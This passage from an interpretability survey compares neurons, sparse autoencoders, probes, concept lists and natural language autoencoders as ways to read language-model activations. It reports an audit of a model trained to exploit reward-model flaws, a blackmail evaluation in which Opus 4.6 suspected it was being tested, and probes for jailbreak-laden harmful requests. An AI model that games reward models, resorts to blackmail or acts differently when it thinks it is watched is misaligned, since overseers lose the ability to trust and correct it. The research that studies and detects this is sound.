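In *GLUScope*, which presents a tool for examining such neurons, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) note that the four combinations sometimes have quite different functions. Counting by pole merges the first combination with the last, and the second with the third. The merging matters less for strong firings, which usually need an open gate.

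### Sorting a neuron's firings by what they do

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

Tigges and colleagues first tested how many neurons the model needs at once. For each token, they kept the 320 neurons that fired most strongly among the 4,096 in each layer's chosen experts, and set the rest to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9%. They call this effect modest, but a small change in loss can correspond to a large change in training compute. In the earlier invented example, ten times as much compute lowered the loss from 2.2 to 2.0. At that rate, a 2.9% increase would be equivalent to training the model with about half as much compute.

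For each firing, they then traced which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons it affected. They grouped firings with similar causes and effects into modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron that usually fires for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

Modes are a different standard from that of the Claude 3 Sonnet comparison, which tested whether the text that activated a neuron had a common subject. Tigges and colleagues treat similarity of text as secondary, because a neuron may do the same thing in passages that look unrelated. Modes are useful for studying how the model computes its answer, but detecting a concept still requires a neuron that fires on that concept and little else.

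AI agents wrote a description of each neuron after running experiments on it, and the researchers tested the descriptions in several ways:

- A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text.
- A model predicted the neuron's strength on each token. Using these predictions in place of the neuron's strong firings repaired 73% of the damage from switching it off, measured against the most that the test could repair.
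- A model used the description to write new text, which made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The detection result has the same weakness as similar tests of latents, since random text contains few near misses. The writing test shows that the description includes something that drives the neuron, but a description can pass by including just one strong trigger. Simulation is the strictest test because it measures the effect on the model. But it tests one neuron at a time, and small errors could add up if descriptions replaced thousands of neurons at once. When Gao and colleagues replaced all the latents of a GPT-2 Small dictionary in a similar way, they lost most of what the dictionary had preserved.

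Descriptions also work best when neurons activate strongly. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

### Reading a neuron by what it writes

Most names for neurons describe the text that makes them fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, also looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream. Whatever makes a neuron fire, it adds a multiple of its fixed output vector w, and only the size and sign of that multiple change.

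They translated w into words with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced in July 2026. For each layer, the J-lens measures how a small change to the residual stream there would change the stream at the final layer, on the same token and later ones, and averages this effect over 1,000 prompts. They applied the average effect to w and converted the result into token scores, as the model normally does with its final stream. This gives a list of the words that the neuron tends to make more likely.

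One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct shows why this can help. It fires on two seemingly unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automatic description doesn't mention what they share, but the J-lens shows that the neuron adds "John" in both cases. Its activation is negative when its gate is open, so the relevant vector is −w.

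Using the J-lens, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. By this measure, many neurons that look polysemantic from their inputs have a single, readable output. But the J-lens can only show single-token concepts, and its results are noisy in roughly the first third of a model. A neuron that mainly sends later layers information that no single token expresses could therefore look simpler than it is.

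A neuron with a clear output can also be a poor detector. The "John" neuron fires on both the Gospel and the password tool, so it would have low precision for either. It could do well for the concept "the model is about to output John". Whether a concept has its own neuron therefore depends on whether the list describes the model's input or its upcoming output.

Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This would let researchers combine neurons from different layers without translating between them. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Looking for a single neuron per fact would therefore usually fail, even though the information can be read from several neurons together.

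In the companion post *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful in practice. They or a Claude agent picked neurons for a concept using the passages that most activate each neuron, its automatic description and its J-lens words, without training on labelled examples. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than trained classifiers. Adding the neurons' output vectors to the residual stream steered models about as well as trained methods did.

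These detection tests are closer to a coverage test than the Goodfire ones, because they start with something a person wants to find and look for neurons that match it. The neurons did worse than trained classifiers, which suggests that the models represent information about harmful text that the chosen neurons don't capture. The post also describes how comparing a model's neurons before and after further training helped an auditor find hidden behaviors that the training had added.

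### Larger models use more neurons per token

Goodfire's sparsity figures came from one model. In a reply on the forum LessWrong, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, reported measurements on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The study kept the 2.9% limit on the increase in loss and asked how many neurons a model needs on each token to stay within it. In all four families of dense models (those without separate experts), the share of neurons fell as the models grew. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed rose:

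| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, so 286,000 neurons is about 4,600 per layer. The Gemma 3 dictionaries use at most 150 latents at one place in the model. The two figures aren't matched for accuracy, since replacing activations with a dictionary's reconstructions may raise the loss by more or less than 2.9%. Still, someone trying to read everything happening on one token would have far more neurons than latents to go through.

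This is consistent with the claim that each neuron has one main function, because a model could use 286,000 simple neurons at once. Not every question requires reading them all, as the subject-verb circuits of about 200 neurons show. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test the 90% estimate.

According to the reply, Goodfire's figure of 7.8% also leaves out some of the model's active neurons. The model has a shared expert that processes every token, in addition to the experts that the router chooses, and Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert untouched. If its neurons are counted, their method kept about 18% of the active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, 12% were enough to keep the loss within the same limit.

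Neurons in a mixture-of-experts model may also look more selective than they are, because the router sends each expert only certain tokens. In two such models, routing accounted for much of the apparent selectivity. Nobody has yet tested whether this is true of the Goodfire model, where the choice of expert depends less on the token itself.

Another LessWrong user, testingthewaters (2026), objects in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that the results depend on the text used for testing. A description that predicts a neuron's firing on ordinary text may fail on gibberish, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, or patterns the model first encounters in the prompt. These cases matter for safety because people often want to interpret a model to anticipate behavior that ordinary text doesn't reveal.

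### What a complete set of neurons leaves out

The sum at the start of this section reproduces an MLP layer's output exactly, which no SAE does. But the sum uses the neurons' firing strengths, and a reader has only their names. If a neuron called "Colorado" fires for a tornado, its contribution to the sum is still correct, but its name is misleading. Weak firings are also easy to ignore when naming a neuron, even though removing all of them raises the loss. A test of how complete the names are would have to replace the firing strengths of many neurons at once with those predicted from their names, then measure what the model can still do.

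Neurons also leave out attention, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens. Arora and colleagues write the residual stream after layer i as

r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾

where a⁽ⁱ⁾ is the attention output and m⁽ⁱ⁾ is the MLP output. Neurons account only for the m terms. If attention copies "the subject is plural" from an earlier word to the current one, the stream at the current word contains that information even if no neuron there has fired for it. An SAE trained on the residual stream could have a latent for it, because the SAE receives the whole sum.

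This difference may explain how neurons can be readable in models that also use superposition. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream, where compression is much more necessary, but not among the neurons. Linsefors argues that superposition in both places would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile. If so, neurons could be good dictionary entries for what each MLP layer computes, while the residual stream would still need a learned dictionary. The fixed number of neurons also limits single-neuron coverage, since researchers can't add neurons for rare concepts the way they can add latents.

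### Decomposing the weights

A related approach looks for parts in the model's weights and can include attention. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits each weight matrix into simple pieces that each read one direction and write another. The pieces are trained to add up to the original weights, with only a few needed on any input. The model must still work when an adversary chooses which of the unneeded pieces to switch off. In a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, the pieces were about as interpretable as transcoder latents and showed less feature splitting. The method also found attention computations spread across several heads (the parallel units of an attention layer), and Bushnaq and colleagues used the pieces to change by hand how the model predicts emotions. Linsefors, a coauthor, notes that the method found fewer working pieces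 in the MLP layers than there are neurons, which is some evidence against superposition there. The method is hard to scale. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) ties each piece to a feature in the model's activations and trains it to reproduce the output of a single matrix, which makes it possible to work with models as large as Qwen3-8B. On one matrix from Gemma 2 2B, a judge had to pick out the passage that didn't belong with four that activated the same piece. The judge succeeded 62% of the time with this method and 20% with Bushnaq and colleagues' method, the same as guessing. Cao and colleagues tested only one matrix in each of three models, so a full decomposition of a large model's weights is still some way off.

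## Do probes, fixed concept lists or written descriptions do better?

Neurons and SAE latents exist before anyone knows what they stand for. With a probe or a fixed concept list, a person chooses the concept first and then finds a direction for it. A third approach has a language model describe each activation in free text, which requires neither a list of concepts nor a dictionary of directions.

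### Probes and averaged differences

A linear probe learns its direction from examples labelled as having the concept or not. A simpler method takes the difference between two averages:

w = (average activation with the concept) − (average activation without it)

The result w is the concept's direction. With both methods, whoever labels the examples chooses the concepts. Anyone can add a concept by collecting examples of it, so coverage has no fixed limit, but neither method reveals a concept that nobody thought to label.

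SAEs might still improve probes, because a classifier that uses a few meaningful latents is less able to fit noise than one with thousands of weights. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page. They recorded Gemma 2 9B's activation on the last token of each text and used sparse probing to train SAE probes on 16 or 128 latents. For comparison, they trained five kinds of classifier, including an ordinary linear probe, directly on the activations.

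Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE probes would improve test scores for a practitioner who chooses the method that does best on a separate set of examples. Choosing by test score would have made SAEs look better than they were, because there were many SAE probes to pick from. With up to 1,024 training examples, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes also did not improve the average score when examples were scarce or one class was much rarer than the other. They did no better than linear probes when some of the training labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts.

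One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64, and it did not activate on the French phrase. The English score alone would have suggested that the dictionary covered the concept. Another latent picked out places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic name was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so a search of the latents' names would have missed it.

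An earlier experiment at Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset. Those probes used each latent's highest strength anywhere in the text, not just on the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when the competing probes could also use the whole text.

### Latents chosen by name

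In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods for detecting concepts and for steering a model towards them. They took 500 concepts from the names of latents in open dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and had GPT-4o mini write texts containing each concept. Methods that needed training got 144 labelled examples per concept. The detection test included difficult negatives, such as texts that used a related word in a different sense.

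For steering, a language model rated how well each response included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read as fluent English. The combined score runs from 0 to 2 and is low if any of the three ratings is low.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
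| SAE latent chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Classifier using word counts | 0.914 | – |
| SAE latent whose name supplied the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA (training a small set of added weights) | – | 0.615 |

The two SAE rows differ greatly in detection. The dictionaries usually had a latent that detected the concept well, but it often wasn't the latent named after that concept. Much of the apparent gap in coverage therefore came from bad names. But a classifier that only counted words did about as well as the better-chosen latents, so many of these concepts must have been easy to recognise from vocabulary. The test also can't show how many concepts lack a latent, because every concept on the list came from a latent's name.

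The linear probe was among the best methods for detection and among the worst for steering. A direction that separates two sets of texts may therefore have little effect on what the model writes.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that better names would also improve steering with SAEs. They matched latents for Gemma 2 9B with the tags that users give to posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, such as "baseball". On several of the site's forums, the matched latents steered the model about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, though less well than prompting. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best 50 or so matches and left out rare tags, so their result doesn't show that the dictionary has a good latent for most tags.

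### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test on harmful intent in user requests, a concept that matters for safety. They trained probes on harmful and harmless prompts, some with added jailbreaks (text designed to get around a model's safeguards). They then tested the probes on prompts from other datasets with new jailbreaks.

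A linear probe on Gemma 2 9B's activations had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and about 0.999 on new prompts. No single SAE latent could fit even the training data. A probe on about 20 latents could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half of that gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions. Their AUROC was about 0.002 lower on familiar kinds of prompts, and 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new ones, than that of probes trained on the original activations. The SAEs had therefore discarded information the probes needed to generalise. The researchers couldn't tell whether the dictionary lacked the right latents or whether harmful intent isn't a simple combination of a few features.

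The team then gave SAE research a lower priority. In December 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) described the team's move from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to doing work it could test on current models.

SAEs helped Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their data. A latent for question marks was unexpectedly good at separating the harmful prompts from the harmless ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this difference from the data before the comparison, which probably improved the linear probes too. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE to find a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI writing, then showed that they could also find it by looking at the text that most strongly activated an ordinary probe.

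### Finding concepts that nobody listed

In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue that the negative results come from tasks where the researcher already knows the concept. In other tasks the concepts are unknown, such as finding out which ones make people click on a headline. To do this with probes, a researcher would have to guess the possible answers and label examples of each. An SAE provides a list of candidates without this guesswork.

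Their main example is a method that trains an SAE on vectors representing whole headlines, selects the latents that best predict clicks, and has a language model name them. It produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or using topic models, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful. Their other example is Anthropic's work on how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet. A latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which suggested that the model had already planned the line's last word. Researchers confirmed this by intervening on the model. They would have had little reason to train a "rabbit" probe beforehand.

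Latents can also be useful for discovery even when they are imperfect. If researchers use a latent to form the hypothesis that headlines about protests get more clicks, they can then label the headlines for that concept and test the hypothesis directly. The hypothesis can be correct even if the latent misses half of the headlines about protests, but a filter built on that latent would miss half of its targets.

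This is a good reason to use an incomplete dictionary, but concepts will still be missing from it. If none of the latents predicts clicks, clicks may depend on a concept that the dictionary lacks. Peng, Movva and colleagues also acknowledge that SAEs may prove useful for known concepts. A later auditing experiment showed that SAEs don't always succeed at discovery.

### Dictionaries made from named concepts

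A fixed concept list can also work as a dictionary of directions for rebuilding activations. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) did this for CLIP, which maps images and text into the same vector space and places matching images and captions close together. The vector for the word "dog" can therefore serve as a direction for dogs in images.

As Rocchi and colleagues describe the method, SpLiCE takes the text vectors t₁ to tₘ for a vocabulary of m concepts and finds the strengths c₁ to cₘ that minimise

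‖x − (c₁·t₁ + … + cₘ·tₘ)‖² + λ·(|c₁| + … + |cₘ|)

for each image vector x. This is close to the loss for an SAE with an L1 penalty, but the directions never change. The method only has to search for the strengths.

A language model's activations don't share a space with word vectors in this way, so researchers have to derive concept directions from the activations themselves. In Parsimonious Concept Engineering (PaCE), Luo, Ding and colleagues (2024) used text about each concept on a large list to derive a direction for it. They then wrote new activations as sparse sums of these directions and removed the parts that belonged to undesirable concepts. Wu and colleagues released directions for about 16,000 concepts, as many as a small SAE has latents, but used each direction separately, not in a sum. Adding a concept to such a list doesn't require retraining the directions for the others.

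Each direction is built from a named concept, so it doesn't need to be labeled afterwards. But a named direction may not work, because the averaging method produces one for any word, even if the model barely represents the concept. The length of the list is therefore weak evidence of coverage.

When a concept isn't on the list, the method can report a listed concept that isn't in the image, which is worse than reporting nothing. Suppose an image contains only one concept, which is unlisted and has a direction u of length 1. The nearest listed direction, t, has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with u, and no other listed direction overlaps with u. The best strength for t is then 0.6 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.2 the method reports the absent concept at a strength of 0.5. The squared error is 0.65, so a careful reader could notice that something is missing but couldn't tell what. An SAE can make a similar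 mistake, but training moves its directions towards common patterns that the SAE reconstructs badly.

### Concepts longer than one token

Many concepts have names that span several tokens, which makes them hard to find with methods such as the J-lens that translate activations into single tokens. Such a method may show "black" when the model is representing a black hole. Adding the vectors for the separate tokens doesn't solve the problem, because "black hole" and "hole black" would have the same sum.

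*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, August 2026) introduced Concept Lens. It uses the J-lens or a similar method to find likely first tokens, then has the model complete each one into a phrase that fits the original text, which produces a new list of candidates for each text. It then puts each candidate into a fixed prompt with a request to remember the concept, followed by an unrelated sentence about Paris. The activations on that sentence, minus their usual values, give a direction for the whole phrase. Finally, the method ranks the candidates by how well their directions match the original activation.

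To check the directions, Gong and colleagues took 500 words that are normally single tokens, split each into two pieces, and derived directions from the pieces. The derived direction was closest to the original word's direction for at least 98% of words in each of the five models they tested.

They then tested the full method on 2,400 incomplete sentences that each hinted at a concept without naming it. The right concept was among the top ten results for 36.6% of the sentences on average with the J-lens, 54.5% with a newer method called R-lens, and 21.7% with Template Lens, which uses a list fixed in advance. These scores are somewhat generous because a concept counted if it reached the top ten at any of several layers.

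The failures came mainly from missing candidates. When the researchers added the right answer to the candidates, it reached the top ten for 80.2 to 98.8% of sentences, depending on the model and lens. Without that addition, the range was 23.1 to 61.9%. Concept Lens makes the list flexible, but it still can't find a concept that isn't a candidate. It also ranks concepts one by one and doesn't add them up to rebuild the activation, so it has no error term to measure how much the list leaves out.

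### Describing an activation in words

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the list with ordinary text. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic published in May 2026, consists of two language models. The verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Both train to reduce the same error:

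error = average of ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

The verbalizer starts as a copy of the model under study, and the reconstructor as a copy of its earlier layers. For their initial training, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a model would likely consider when predicting the next word. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these descriptions from activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the descriptions.

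In the main stage of training, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write those that lead to better reconstructions. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting far from its earlier writing, because a description could produce a low reconstruction error without being readable English.

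The NLAs explained 30 to 40% of the variance after the first stage and 60 to 80% by the end. That is a lot for a few paragraphs of text, but the figures aren't directly comparable with those for SAEs because the researchers scaled every activation to the same length and studied different models.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions became more informative, using five tasks in which they knew something the activation should contain, such as a user's occupation. Scores improved on all five for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification task, Opus 4.6's score rose from 83% to 86%. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all these tasks, so the results show that the descriptions contain real information, but not that they reveal anything hidden.

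Editing a description provides some causal evidence. For the rhyming couplet, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes throughout the description. They rebuilt an activation from each version and added the difference to the model's activation at the end of the first line. About half the time, the model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house".

### An audit with a hidden cause

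The auditing experiment used a version of Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The model had learned about these flaws from documents describing a fictional Oxford study. An AI agent had to discover the model's odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and also that the model had learned that these habits exploit reward models.

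Agents with an NLA could find this root cause without access to the training data. SAEs didn't reliably help in any version of the experiment. The SAEs had latents for individual habits, but not for the idea that connected them. Peng, Movva and colleagues recommend SAEs for discovering unknown concepts, which was the task here, so the result is evidence against relying on SAEs even for that purpose.

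The comparison slightly favored the NLA. Both tools were trained on general text that didn't include the documents, but the NLA started from the weights of the model under study, which had already learned from them. The SAE didn't have this advantage, and in earlier work an SAE trained on text that included the documents did help. The NLA's success also depended on the layer, as one trained on activations from later in the model mentioned the habits but not reward models. Agents with an NLA found the root cause more often than those without one when they could search the data from all stages of training. If they could search only the first stage's data, which contained the documents, a simple search worked well and the NLA added nothing.

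### Good reconstruction from false descriptions

NLA descriptions often contain made-up claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model compare the claims in descriptions with the original text. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, 64% of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about themes were right, compared with 28% of its claims about particular people or things and 24% of its claims about details.

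True claims were more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, which helps to tell them apart. Deleting a true claim also harmed the reconstruction more on average, but the difference was too noisy to verify individual claims. These checks cover only claims about the text that the model had read, and nobody can directly check claims about what the model believes.

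In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that the training goal is the problem. A good reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify the activation, but the description can still be wrong. Similarly, a librarian can find a book from its shelf number, even though the number doesn't describe the plot.

The Alignment Forum experiment provides strong evidence for this. The researchers trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One started from Claude's normal descriptions of text snippets, and the other from descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false.

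| Starting descriptions | Explained variance after training | True claims at the start | True claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs rebuilt activations almost equally well, although nearly everything the second one wrote was false. This is partly because even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA trained to describe only the end of the text reached 0.67. The false claims may also have followed patterns that the reconstructor could decode, such as being loosely related to the topic.

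These NLAs were much less truthful than Anthropic's, so the percentages may not carry over to larger models. The lack of connection between reconstruction and truth may still hold there, because the Opus 4.6 NLA produced far more true claims than these NLAs but explained less of the variance (0.61).

Studies also differ on whether training increases the rate of false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed about the same, but it rose in the Qwen experiment. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, also saw it rise. They slowed the increase by training the reconstructor to model the whole range of activations that would fit a description, instead of predicting just one as an ordinary NLA does. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced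 false claims with other changes, such as using activations from several layers and tokens. They found that every auditing score improved early in training but some fell as it continued, so more accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a more useful description.

### Does an open vocabulary solve the coverage problem?

An NLA can mention any concept that has a name or can be explained in a sentence, so it isn't limited by size the way a dictionary is. It doesn't need a separate entry for each London borough, and it can combine "large city" and "New York State" in a phrase whose meaning is clear.

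But the verbalizer sometimes leaves out concepts that it is able to describe. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. The NLA's descriptions often omitted this suspicion, even on tokens next to the words that expressed it. The verbalizer may also be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behavior.

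Researchers can measure the coverage of written descriptions much as they do for latents. With labelled examples of each concept on a list, they can calculate precision and recall for mentions of a concept instead of activations of a latent. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) similarly judges whether each claim is true of the activation and based on it, because a single score for a whole description can hide false claims among true ones.

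The verbalizer's descriptions are harder to check than the output of a probe or an SAE, which apply a simple formula to the activation. The verbalizer is a full language model, so it may infer something plausible that the activation doesn't contain. Anthropic's researchers therefore treat its descriptions as hypotheses and test them with other methods. For example, when Opus 4.6 ignored a wrong answer from a software tool, the descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out the right answer. An analysis based on SAE features supported this.

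NLAs also take a lot of compute. At 500 tokens per activation, describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would take 5 million tokens. Probes and SAEs need little enough compute to run on far more text, so researchers could use an NLA to find a candidate concept and then a probe to monitor it.

| Approach | Source of the concepts | What coverage means | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | Patterns that help to rebuild activations | How many concepts one or a few latents can detect | Missing, divided or badly named latents |
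| Probe or averaged difference | Examples that someone has labelled | How many concepts have a direction that works on new text | Concepts that nobody labelled, and misleading clues in the examples |
| Fixed concept list | A vocabulary chosen in advance | How many concepts are listed with a working direction | Unlisted concepts that appear under the wrong name |
| Natural language autoencoder | A language model's own wording | How often descriptions mention the concepts that are present, and how often they are right | Invented claims, omissions and high cost |
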